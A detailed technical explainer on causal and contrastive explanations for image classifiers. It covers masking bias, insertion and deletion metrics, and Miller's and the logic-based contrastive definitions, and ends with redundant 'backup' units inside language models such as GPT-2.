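No neutral colour avoids the problem. Black looks like a shadow or a dark object, and it can't hide anything that is already black, such as a tyre. *Overinterpretation* uses the mean value over all images, on the grounds that it is "presumably least informative to a trained classifier". That is a reasonable guess, but an image with a large grey area is still unlike most photographs.

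Saachi Jain and colleagues named this problem missingness bias in 2022. They blacked out parts of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet's predictions shifted towards unrelated labels such as "crossword puzzle". A vision transformer, which can leave the hidden squares out of its input, was much less affected. This suggests that a mask that tests one network fairly may be a poor test for another.

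Another approach is to retrain the network on masked images so that it adapts to the mask. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues took the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest, removed them from all the training and test images, and trained a new network on what remained. If the new network did almost as well as the old one, the method had probably missed the important pixels. Many popular methods did no better than a random ranking.

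However, retraining isn't much help with a single decision. The new network is not the one that made the decision, and it may use evidence that the first network ignored. If both wings of a bird are equally good evidence, a network that relied on the left wing can be replaced by one that relies on the right with no loss of accuracy, even though the left wing was part of the reason for the first network's label.

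Chockler and colleagues would reply, as they do when defending the independence of pixels, that partly covered images like those in the Photobombing dataset are valid inputs. This is a good answer to the objection that masked images are meaningless, but a weaker answer to missingness bias, for two reasons. First, Chockler and colleagues placed the patches so that the network's label would not change, so the dataset leaves out cases where covering part of an image changed the label. Second, a photograph with a patch on it is much closer to an ordinary photograph than a few visible pixels on a blank background.

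The reply therefore works better for the necessity check than for the sufficiency check. When the explanation is small, the necessity check hides only a few percent of the photograph, while the sufficiency check hides nearly everything else. If only the sufficiency result changes when the user switches to another masking value, the mask is a likely source of the problem.

Some problems are easy to rule out:

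- **The blank image may already have the original label.** According to Kelly and Chockler, ReX checks for this automatically.
- **The explanation may depend on one colour.** Repeating the search with black, grey and another photograph as the mask shows which pixels turn up each time.
- **The masking value may not be the colour the user expects,** as with the grey 0 in the ReX tutorial. If someone shifts all the pixel values before they reach the network, and adjusts the network's first layer to match, the explanation stays the same only if the masking value shifts too.

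### Insertion and deletion curves

The checks so far apply to a single set of pixels, whereas insertion and deletion curves, introduced in the 2018 RISE paper, score a whole ranking of pixels.

The insertion scores in the last section are areas under the insertion curve, which plots the network's confidence as pixels appear on a blank image, highest-ranked first. A good ranking gives a large area. The deletion curve plots confidence as pixels in the full photograph are masked in the same order. Confidence should fall early, so a small area is supposed to be good.

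The whole insertion curve is worth looking at, because a dip in the middle shows that adding pixels lowered the model's confidence. The area under the curve alone does not show this.

ReX has high insertion scores but mediocre deletion scores. Chockler and colleagues attribute the deletion scores to the photographs, not the ranking. In their example, the starfish photograph with four separate explanations, ReX's ranking had an insertion score of 0.97, which is very good, and a deletion score of 0.32, which looks poor. Masking the first explanation leaves three others, so the network's confidence stays high for a long time as masking continues. A bison photograph with only one area of interest had a better deletion score of 0.1.

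The toy classifier behaves in the same way. Count "bird" as a confidence of 1 and anything else as 0, rank the patches C, A, B, D, and join the points with straight lines:

| Classifier | Confidence as patches appear | Insertion | Confidence as patches disappear | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, or A and B | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 |
| C only | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 |

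No ranking could achieve a deletion score below 0.375 for the first classifier, because hiding a single patch never removes the label. The classifier's higher score is therefore not evidence against the ranking.

This explains why deletion scores differ between photographs. It doesn't explain why one tool should do worse than another on the *same* photographs, which is what the ReX paper's tables show. For the ResNet50 and the ImageNet photographs, the averages were:

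| Tool | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| NoiseTunnel | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| ReX | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| RISE | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.01 | 0.41 |

Chockler and colleagues also argue that a ranking can get a better (lower) deletion score by being close to random after the first explanation, because random masking breaks up all the other explanations at once. The KernelSHAP row supports this. For a completely random ranking, the insertion and deletion curves should have the same area on average, because both show the network random selections of pixels. KernelSHAP's two scores are almost equal here and on the other two networks (0.354 and 0.352 on the ViT, 0.404 and 0.406 on ConvNeXt). So its ranking seems about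 as informative as a random one, yet it beats LIME, ReX, RISE and Grad-CAM on deletion.

This is probably because scattered masking damages the whole picture, while a tool that ranks compact areas removes one area and leaves the rest intact. The three tools with the lowest deletion scores all use gradients to score pixels individually. LRP also scores pixels but has a high deletion score, so this can't fully explain the scores. Still, deletion isn't a good way to choose between the tools, because a random order would probably beat most of the better ones on this measure.

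A user may reasonably want to know how soon a ranking covers everything the network needs, which is the question behind the deletion curve. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024) address it more directly in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*. They rescale the scores from several popular tools to run from 0 to 1, keep the pixels above a cut-off, and measure how sufficient, how necessary and how large the resulting set is. Repeating this for many cut-offs gives separate results for each measure, so a tool's strength at finding sufficient sets doesn't obscure a weakness at finding necessary ones. Their method still has to replace the missing pixels with something, so it doesn't avoid the masking problem.

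### What the pixels mean to a person

An explanation can pass every check above and still look like nonsense to people. *Overinterpretation* gives an example from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes. Networks classified the pictures very accurately from 5% of the pixels, but people who saw the same pixels were right only 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

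*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* also reports that these patterns are enough to reach high accuracy on test images, so they are real regularities in the dataset and not artefacts of the mask. So the explanation is correct, but the network has learned something that people don't recognise and that may not hold outside the dataset. Kelly and Chockler accept this possibility, and say they don't claim causal explanations are easier to interpret than other kinds.

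The size and position of an explanation can be informative even when its content isn't. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) compared different networks' minimal sufficient sets for the same images in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. Size and position differed between architectures by more than chance would explain, and the ConvNeXt and EVA networks differed most from the rest. An explanation therefore applies only to the network it was computed for, so an explanation from a ResNet50 doesn't justify a label from a ConvNeXt, even if the two labels agree.

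They also found that misclassified images tend to have larger sets than correctly classified ones. A user can measure the size of an explanation without knowing the right answer, so an unusually large one might be a reason to look at the image again. But it has to be compared with other explanations from the same network, since a size that is normal for a vision transformer would be very large for a ResNet50. The finding is also about averages, so we can't tell from it how often a large explanation means a wrong label.

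Medical images give a clearer standard, because doctors can mark where the tumour is. In *MRxaI*, a paper from a 2025 workshop on explainable AI in medicine, Nathan Blake and colleagues compared ReX with other tools on brain scans. They found most of the black-box tools unsuitable for the task, but ReX did about as well as Grad-CAM. Chockler and colleagues attribute LIME's weak results in this comparison to its use of image patches that have no medical meaning.

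The result suggests that a tool's performance on photographs of animals and buses is a poor guide to its performance on scans. The result isn't independent evidence for ReX, because Chockler and Kelly worked on both the tool and the comparison. Agreement with a doctor's outline is also an ambiguous measure. If a network has learned to recognise tumours from a mark left by the scanner, a correct explanation will point to the mark and get a low score.

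None of this shows that doctors make better decisions with such explanations. In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues still left it to future work to find out whether clinicians consider the team's altered scans useful for checking a model.

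## Building a contrastive explanation: why this label rather than that one

A necessary explanation identifies pixels whose masking changes the label, but the user cannot choose the new label. Masking the muzzle in Kelly and Chockler's colobus image changed the label to "guenon". This helps a user who wondered why the label wasn't "guenon", but not one who expected "gibbon".

### Crow or magpie?

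In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), Tim Miller imagines a classifier that correctly labels a photograph "crow". If someone asks why, it seems reasonable to highlight the beak, feathers, wings and feet. But this is a poor answer if they ask why the label is "crow" rather than "magpie", because magpies have those too. A better answer would point to a difference, such as the magpie's white colouring. The label the classifier gave is called the fact, and the alternative the person has in mind is called the foil.

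Miller's definition formalises the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition of 1990. Under this condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a causal difference between P and not-Q, which consists of a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event among the events that led to Q not happening.

People often leave the foil unspoken, so they can get an answer to the wrong question. A journalist supposedly asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

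The philosopher Dennis Temple argued in 1988 that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", so these questions don't need their own theory. If a classifier gives one label per image, "crow and not magpie" is true exactly when "crow" is true. The two then have the same Halpern–Pearl causes, and on Temple's reading the answer would be the same for every foil. Lipton replied that we can answer a "rather than" question without knowing all the causes of the fact, so it must mean something else.

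Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question. A *counterfactual* question concerns one input and an imagined label, as in "why crow rather than magpie?" A *bi-factual* question concerns two actual outcomes, as in "why did this photograph get the label 'crow' and that one 'magpie'?" The two outcomes may also come from different networks, as when an updated version gives the same photograph a new label. They don't have to exclude each other, since someone can ask why two very different photographs got the same label.

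### A pair of causes

For a counterfactual question, Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair, written ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩. The first half gives the actual values of some variables, and the second half gives values that those variables would have in a situation where the foil is true. If φ is the fact and ψ the foil, the pair must satisfy five conditions:

- **CC1:** X = x is an actual cause of φ, or part of one, under the 2015 version.
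- **CC2:** ψ is false in the actual situation.
- **CC3:** Some intervention on the model creates a situation in which X = x′ is an actual cause of ψ, or part of one.
- **CC4 (difference):** Every variable in X has a different value in x′ than in x.
- **CC5 (maximality):** No larger pair satisfies CC1 to CC4.

CC5 requires the largest pair, whereas AC3 requires the smallest cause. CC4 has already removed whatever the fact and the foil share, so Miller wants to keep everything that remains.

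His example is a classifier that identifies insects and spiders from five features:

| Label | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

If the features don't match any row, the output is "unknown". Suppose the input matches the third row and someone asks why the output is "bee" rather than "fly".

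1. Changing any one of the five features turns "bee" into "unknown" and so removes the label. Each feature is therefore an actual cause of "bee" by itself, including the six legs, and satisfies CC1.
2. The output isn't "fly", so CC2 holds.
3. For the wings, imagine an input with no stinger and two wings. Its label is "fly", and having two wings is a but-for cause of that label, so CC3 holds. Four and two are different numbers, so CC4 holds too.
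4. The same works for the stinger, which a bee has and a fly lacks.
5. The legs fail. CC4 requires a number other than six, but no input with eight legs, say, gets the label "fly". We could force the output to "fly" by hand, but then the legs would have no effect on it, so CC3 would still fail.
6. Five eyes and compound eyes drop out for the same reason as the legs.

This leaves two contrastive causes, ⟨stinger, no stinger⟩ and ⟨4 wings, 2 wings⟩. They don't merge into one larger pair, because each feature is a complete cause of "bee" and no minimal cause contains both.

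Other foils give different answers for the same input:

| Why "bee" rather than … | Features that differ |
|---|---|
| fly | stinger, wings |
| beetle | stinger, wings, number of eyes |
| spider | all five |

The legs matter only if the person had expected "spider".

Neither cause in the first row is enough to produce the foil by itself. Removing the stinger but leaving four wings gives "unknown", not "fly", so the user needs the complete list. Miller seems to have this in mind, since he follows the definition with a theorem about all the contrastive causes taken together. The theorem is meant to capture the idea that if the foil's causes held in another situation, the foil would hold there too.

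Bi-factual questions compare two real situations, so they don't need an imagined one. Each half of the pair comes from the causes of a different outcome, and the difference condition again removes what the halves share.

### What the person asking already knows

A contrastive cause concerns one situation. To get from there to an explanation, Miller follows the 2005 definition of explanation by Halpern and Pearl and brings in K, the set of contexts that the person considers possible. A pair ⟨X = x, X = x′⟩ is a contrastive explanation if:

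- **CE1:** In every context in K, the fact is true and the foil is false.
- **CE2:** The pair is a contrastive cause in every context in K where X = x. Here the underlying causes only have to satisfy AC1 and AC2, so they need not be minimal.
- **CE3:** No smaller pair satisfies CE2.
- **CE4:** The person isn't already sure about either half. X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, and after some intervention the same is true of X = x′.

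So the person must know what the output was but not why. This requirement is sensible for a forest fire, but it causes a problem in the insect example. Only one row of the table gives "bee", so anyone who knows the table and the output can work out all five features. By CE1, K then contains only inputs that match that row, and the stinger is present in all of them, which violates CE4. No contrastive explanation exists for this person, although "it has a stinger and four wings" would surely be a good answer. For the definition to give one, K must include uncertainty about the classifier itself, such as whether its table lists two wings or four for a bee.

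### A fire explained by a match that nobody dropped

Miller's definition has a more serious problem, which McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, trace to the definition of explanation that he started from. Halpern later replaced that definition with the one the image papers use. McAreavey and Liu illustrate the problem with a forest fire that can start in two ways:

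FF = L or (MD and B)

L is lightning, MD is a dropped match, and B is spilled benzine. The person asking knows that lightning struck, and that if anyone dropped a match, there was benzine too. They want to know why there was a fire rather than no fire.

One of the answers that satisfies Miller's definition is ⟨no match, match⟩. In words, the forest burned because nobody dropped a match, and it would have taken a match to prevent the fire. McAreavey and Liu call this "seemingly nonsensical". It comes about as follows:

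1. If there was also a match and benzine, removing the lightning wouldn't have prevented the fire. Lightning is then not an actual cause by itself, so it can't be the explanation across all of K.
2. Adding "no match" restricts attention to the contexts where everything depended on the lightning. "Lightning and no match" therefore counts as an explanation under the 2005 definition.
3. Contrastive explanations can use parts of ordinary ones, so "no match" can stand alone as the first half of the pair.
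4. For the second half, imagine there was no lightning and no benzine. "A match but no benzine" then explains why there was no fire, since the match would have started one if there had been benzine. "Match" is part of that explanation.

McAreavey and Liu propose two new versions. One uses Halpern's later definition of explanation, and the other uses a definition by Borner, who had found counterintuitive results in Halpern's. Borner lets an explanation leave out part of a sufficient cause only if the person is already certain of that part. Borner also distinguishes *potential* explanations, which the person can't yet confirm, from *actual* ones, which are true in every context in K. On the fire they compare like this:

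| Underlying definition | Explanations of the fire | Why fire rather than no fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl, 2005 | lightning, together with any one of: match, no match, benzine, no benzine | ⟨match, no match⟩, ⟨no match, match⟩, ⟨benzine, no benzine⟩, ⟨no benzine, benzine⟩ |
| Halpern's later version | lightning; match | ⟨lightning, no lightning⟩, ⟨match, no match⟩ |
| Borner, potential | match and benzine | ⟨match, no match⟩, ⟨benzine, no benzine⟩ |
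| Borner, actual | lightning | ⟨lightning, no lightning⟩ |

The table leaves out the trivial answer that there was a fire because there was a fire, which some of the definitions also allow.

Both revisions remove the absurd answers. Borner objected that Halpern's version gives "match" alone and leaves the person to deduce the benzine. Borner's own version gives the match and the benzine together, but the contrastive version separates them into two pairs, because the absence of either is enough to stop that way of starting the fire. Someone who hears only one pair must again deduce the other factor.

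McAreavey and Liu also show that Miller's definition and their two revisions of it have the same structure, which works with any definition of explanation. It starts with an explanation of the fact and an explanation of the foil under some intervention. The contrastive explanation is the largest pair of parts, one from each explanation, in which every variable's value differs between the two. This makes contrastive explanations much easier to understand, but they inherit the faults of the underlying definition.

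The insect example works under Halpern's later definition. If K contains one input of each of the four kinds, an ordinary explanation of "bee" has to list all five features, because the spider differs from the bee in every one. The contrastive explanation of "bee" rather than "fly" lists only the stinger and the wings, this time as a single pair.

We can also get this result without a foil. If the person already knows that the input is either a bee or a fly, K contains just those two, and the *ordinary* explanation of "bee" is also "it has a stinger and four wings". Someone who asks "why a crow rather than a magpie?" has probably ruled out dogs and buses already, so one function of the foil is to indicate what K is.

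The equivalence depends on McAreavey and Liu's explicit assumption that the fact and the foil can't both be true in any context in K. A classifier that gives each image one label always satisfies this assumption. But an object detector may correctly find both a dog and a bicycle in one picture, so "why a dog rather than a bicycle?" isn't a proper question about the whole picture.

### Contrastive explanations in logic

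Researchers in logic use "contrastive explanation" for an explanation that needs no foil. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) defines it as a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to change the prediction. When inputs are independent, this is a minimal flipping set, so a label's contrastive explanations in this sense are exactly its actual causes under the 2015 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. For the toy image with all four patches visible, they are {A, C} and {B, C}.

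A *hitting set* of a list of sets contains at least one member of each set on the list. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations are the abductive explanations, and vice versa, so each collection determines the other.

We can check this on the toy image. To hit both {A, C} and {B, C}, we can take C, which is in both, or A from the first and B from the second. This gives {C} and {A, B}, the abductive explanations. To hit both of those, we need C and either A or B, which gives {A, C} and {B, C} again.

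It always works, and the argument is short. We call a set of features *guaranteeing* if no change to the other features can alter the label.

1. Suppose a guaranteeing set S and a flipping set F have no feature in common. Changing F leaves S as it was, so the label can't change. But F is a flipping set, so some change to it does alter the label, which is a contradiction. S therefore hits every flipping set.
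2. Conversely, suppose S hits every flipping set. The features outside S have nothing in common with S, so they can't be a flipping set. No change to them alters the label, so S is guaranteeing.
3. The guaranteeing sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every flipping set, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations. Swapping the roles of S and F gives the other direction. ∎

Nothing in this argument requires the classifier to be monotonic. The less reliable toy classifier, which returns "kite" if the sky is visible and the wing is hidden, and "airliner" if the sky contains an aeroplane, makes a good test:

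| Rules | Allowed changes | Minimal flipping sets | Their minimal hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | masking | {A, C}, {B, C} | {C}, {A, B} |
| with "kite" and "airliner" | masking | {A}, {B, C} | {A, B}, {A, C} |
| with "kite" and "airliner" | any values | {A}, {B, C}, {D} | {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} |

The last column matches the explanations found earlier for all partial maskings and for all possible inputs. It doesn't match ReX's sufficient explanations, which are still {C} and {A, B} because ReX tests them only on a blank background. The duality therefore doesn't extend to ReX's explanations.

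*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the duality implies a feature is in some abductive explanation exactly when it is in some contrastive one. To check whether a feature matters at all, one can therefore search for whichever kind is easier to find. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) recommends finding contrastive examples first and then computing their smallest hitting set, which is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers can often find one.

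*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) reports fast methods for computing both kinds of explanation when the classifier is small enough to write out as a truth table. The toy classifier's table has only sixteen rows, but the table doubles in size with every extra yes-or-no feature, so these methods don't help with photographs.

### Adding a foil to the logical definition

*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* mentions in brackets that it is simple to adapt the definition to a specific target class. Instead of asking for any new label, we ask for the foil. For the less reliable toy classifier, this gives:

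| Why "bird" rather than … | Minimal sets to change |
|---|---|
| any other label | {A}, {B, C}, {D} |
| kite | {A} |
| not bird | {B, C}, {A, C, D} |
| airliner | {D} |

The explanation depends on the foil. The answer to "why not a kite?" is that the wing is visible, while the answer to "why not an airliner?" is that there is no aeroplane in the sky. The last row needs values from outside the photograph because masking can't add an aeroplane.

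The set {A, C, D} in the third row shows how this differs from Miller's definition. Hiding the wing and the head changes the label to "kite", because the sky is still visible. Hiding the sky as well gives "not bird". But if masking is the only allowed change, the minimal flipping sets are {A} and {B, C}, so the visible sky is not part of any actual cause of "bird". D therefore fails CC1 and can't appear in Miller's answer. Hiding the sky helps a user who wants to change the label to "not bird", but the visible sky is not part of the reason the photograph was labelled "bird".

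The hitting sets change too. The only minimal set for "kite" is {A}, so its minimal hitting set is also {A}. A visible wing guarantees that the label isn't "kite", but not that it is "bird". With a foil, the duality therefore gives sufficient reasons for *not* getting the foil.

### What ReX calls contrastive

ReX's *Contrastive Explanations* page uses "contrastive" in a third sense, for sets of pixels that are both sufficient and necessary for a label. In its example photograph of a tandem bicycle, a small set of pixels is enough for the label "tandem", but removing them doesn't take the label away. The contrastive option looks for a set that meets both conditions. The user doesn't name a foil, so this option can't answer "why a tandem rather than a mountain bike?"

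The documentation uses different names from the paper by Kelly and Chockler, where a set that is both sufficient and necessary is "complete". ReX's *Complete Explanations* page uses that word only for a set that also matches the network's original confidence. In its example, the confidence in "ladybird" is 0.4522 for the whole photograph and 0.488 for the contrastive explanation, so the tool has to add pixels that lower the confidence. One caption in Kelly and Chockler's paper uses "contrastive" for a set that is only necessary.

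Kelly and Chockler introduce contrastive explanations as answers to "why did this happen, and not that?" Their logical definition lets "that" be any other label. They state that contrastive explanations in this sense are equivalent to ReX's single-context sufficient explanations "in the same setting". This is false for the toy photograph, where the contrastive explanations are {A, C} and {B, C} and the sufficient ones are {C} and {A, B}. It is true if the input to be explained is the blank image, as in the similar lemma of the ReX paper.

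The three meanings compare as follows, with the original toy classifier, all patches visible and "not bird" as the foil:

| Meaning | What the user gets | Toy image |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | parts of causes that differ between the fact and a named foil | A, B and C, each in its own pair |
| Logic | a minimal set whose change can give any other label | {A, C}, {B, C} |
| ReX | a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary | {A, C}, {B, C} |

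The last two agree here only because the classifier is so simple. They can differ in the same way as necessary and complete explanations.

*Why This and Not That* (Geibinger, 2025) develops another logical framework for questions of the form "why P, but not Q?" Geibinger notes that it differs from the framework of Ignatiev and colleagues, who broadly look for a counterfactual of the form "if H had been true, Q would have been the case".

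### A search for a chosen foil

An image classifier trained on ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so every photograph has 999 possible foils. Masking parts of an image can change the label to only some of them, because it can't give a crow a magpie's white feathers or add a tumour to a healthy scan.

Kelly and Chockler's masking function, which allows another image to serve as the mask, offers a way around this. A search for "crow rather than magpie" could go like this:

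1. Choose a photograph that the network labels "magpie", with the bird in a similar position to the crow.
2. Give each region of the crow photograph a variable. The value 1 keeps the crow's pixels, and 0 replaces them with the magpie photograph's pixels from the same place.
3. Test combinations of regions as ReX does, but count a combination as a success only if the label becomes "magpie". Losing the label "crow" is not enough.
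4. Cut the successful regions into smaller ones, repeat, and rank the pixels.
5. Copy pixels from the magpie photograph in the order of the ranking until the network returns "magpie".
6. Restore the crow's pixels one small area at a time, and leave them restored wherever the label stays "magpie".
7. Show the user both versions of the area that remains, for example black feathers from the crow and white ones from the magpie.

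Step 5 always succeeds eventually, because copying every pixel produces the magpie photograph itself. Step 6 satisfies the difference condition, because an area that looks the same in both photographs can't be needed to change the label. If step 6 repeats until nothing more can go back, restoring any one of the remaining areas removes the label "magpie". Each of these areas is then a but-for cause of "magpie" in the altered image, much as the stinger and the wings were in the insect example.

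To satisfy Miller's CC1 as well, we would have to check that each area is part of a cause of "crow" in the original photograph. Testing this exactly is intractable, but we can look for evidence by hiding the area together with a few others. If this removes the label "crow", and hiding the others alone doesn't, the area belongs to a minimal flipping set.

The result depends heavily on the second photograph. If the magpie is standing on grass and the crow on a roof, the search may return a patch of grass. The network may associate magpies with lawns, or the grass may be an accident of this pair of photographs. Repeating the search with several magpie photographs should help distinguish the two. In the ReX tutorial, each random start used about 110 images, so 20 starts would need about 2,200 runs of the network for each magpie photograph. That is practical for one or two foils that a user has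 in mind, but not for all 999.

Kelly and colleagues' method for altering medical scans already does something like this, since it takes pixel values from a similar scan with the opposite label. Their classifiers have only two labels, so any change of label produces the foil and step 3 needs no special test.

Existing software mostly computes the logical version. A library from CRIL, a computer science laboratory in France, finds contrastive reasons for decision trees. It distinguishes between reasons from which no condition can be removed and reasons with the fewest possible conditions, and can check a reason the user supplies.

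### Do people want this?

Miller cites several user studies as evidence that people want contrastive explanations. Lim and Dey found in 2009 that "why not?" questions were important to users of context-aware applications, which adapt to conditions such as the user's location. In the same year, Haynes and colleagues found that users of a virtual pilot particularly looked for information about contrast cases. In a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues, some intensive-care clinicians using an AI diagnosis system wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Miller interprets this as a bi-factual question, and he found no other work on explainable AI that addresses such questions.

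These studies show which questions people ask, but not whether contrastive answers help them. In a controlled experiment with over 200 participants, which Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami also published in 2009, people who were told why a system had behaved as it did understood it better than people who were told why it had not behaved in some other way. This gives some reason to doubt that contrastive answers help, but it doesn't count directly against Miller's definition, which came nine years later and was not the basis for those explanations. Miller complains that most methods for "why not?" questions only produce a changed input and leave the user to spot the difference between the fact and the foil. He thinks showing the difference explicitly is crucial for helping people understand a decision, but says this step still needs research with users.

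## Applying the definitions to units inside the network

So far the variables have been parts of the input, but they can also be parts of the network, such as neurons, layers, or attention heads, which in a language model copy information from earlier words to the current one. The input is then the context, the trained coefficients determine the equations, and an intervention overwrites one unit's output and recomputes the outputs of all later units.

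Units affect one another, so holding some of them at their actual values can change which ones count as causes. This made no difference for pixels, which don't affect one another.

### A main unit and its backup

Take a network with a main unit M and a backup B. Let e be the strength of the evidence for a bird in the image:

M = e

B = max(0, e − M)

score = M + B, and the label is "bird" if the score is at least 2

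For an image with e = 3, the tests come out like this:

| Intervention | M | B | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 0 | 3 | bird |
| M ← 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | bird |
| M ← 0, with B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not bird |

Removing M alone has no effect, because B fully compensates. But B's actual value was 0, so the 2015 definition lets the tester hold B at 0, and removing M then changes the label. M is therefore an actual cause of "bird". B isn't a cause, since it can't go below 0 and raising it only raises the score. The case has the same structure as the rock-throwing example, with M in Suzy's role. By Halpern's formula, M's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the cause contains one variable and one other variable is held fixed.

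Now suppose B is always active, with B = e. The score is 6, and removing either unit leaves 3, even with the other held at 3. Only the pair {M, B} is a cause. So the tester can find a main unit whose backup is idle by holding units fixed, but still has to search over sets of units when two units make the same contribution at once.

### Do trained networks have backups?

The first well-known case comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers write that name to the output. Other heads, called backup name movers, don't normally do this but start to when the name movers are knocked out.

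McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar for whole layers in *The Hydra Effect*. When they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and so would be an obvious reason for a model to learn backups.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, came closest to running the test in the table above on a real network. They removed GPT-2's three name movers and then also froze the eight known backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The margin is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one:

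| Intervention | Average margin |
|---|---|
| none | 2.57 |
| remove the three name movers | 2.29 |
| remove them and hold the eight backups | 1.72 |

Holding the backups triples the measured loss, from 0.28 to 0.85. Whether this makes the name movers an actual cause depends on the outcome being explained. If the outcome is that the model prefers "Mary", a prompt with these average values doesn't show that they are a cause, because a margin of 1.72 still favours "Mary". If the outcome is a margin of at least 2, some or all of the three name movers form a cause. Each head in that cause has a degree of responsibility of at least 1/11, because the cause contains at most three heads and eight are held.

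It's less clear that backups switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backups were active all along. They too treat the network as a structural causal model, with the prompt as an exogenous variable and the activations as endogenous ones. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two core neurons that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then changed these neurons' activations in steps from their values for a true statement to their values for a matching false one, or the reverse.

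The later units changed roughly linearly with the core's signal, whereas a unit that switches on would stay at rest until some level and then rise. Of the 81 units that the core could reach, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those moved against the core. One neuron in the Gemma model lowered the margin by 2.1 in the ordinary run and raised it by 3.9 after the core's signal was weakened and reversed. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the opposition was already there and that removing the core only releases it. They tested this mainly on one task, although seven of the ten heads they could reach in GPT-2's name circuit behaved the same way.

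The 2015 definition yields an answer under either account, because the tester holds a unit at its actual value. Holding a backup at that value has a different effect from removing it along with the main unit. In GPT-2, Gong and colleagues found that the backups contributed 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. Holding the backups prevents only the increase of 1.11, while removing them also eliminates the original 0.57.

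Some heads called "backup" behave differently. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found that three of the eight had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another went from hurting the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24) when the name movers were removed. Training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair for one name mover grew as the model was trained further on the name task.

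### Mueller's argument

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers take the counterfactual theory of causation for granted and so miss redundant causes. He distinguishes overdetermination from preemption and treats backup heads as preemption, writing that simple removal would find the main unit but not the backup. This seems right when the backup replaces only part of the main unit's lost effect, as in GPT-2. In the toy network, the backup replaces all of it, so simple removal finds neither unit.

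Mueller also points out that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, a unit may make no difference to the output even if it affects a second unit that does. Researchers who keep only units that affect the output can therefore miss earlier steps. When Mueller traced what drives a unit for continuing number sequences in a small model, he found detectors for numbers and for lists of numbers that the original, output-based circuit had left out.

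Mueller considers two objections. The first is that missing a few causes is acceptable when there are so many units to search. He replies that networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so searches would miss the same kinds every time. The second is that networks are continuous, so even a redundant unit should have a small measurable effect. He replies that researchers usually keep only units whose effect is above some cut-off, which turns the continuous effects back into a yes-or-no list.

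The second objection has some force, and Mueller concedes part of it. He wrote that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that units' effects often add up, so each unit can be found. Later work makes redundancy look more likely. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) reports sets of attention heads that are each sufficient for a task and overlap little, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) finds "or" structures in GPT-2's name circuit. But a set that is sufficient when everything else is switched off may not have caused the output in the ordinary run.

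As a remedy, he recommends injecting activity into units as well as removing it. In the toy network, for an image with e = 0, setting M to 3 gives "bird", so injection finds M. But setting B to 3 also gives "bird", although B had no effect on the original image's label. Like ReX's search from a blank image, injection finds what *could* produce the label, without distinguishing it from what produced the label this time.

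*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts that a unit may play a role even if intervening on it has no effect, but replies that every science that learns from interventions faces overdetermined causes. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the problem is fatal, but Mueller doesn't think so, since he still considers counterfactual theories the most useful ones for neural networks.

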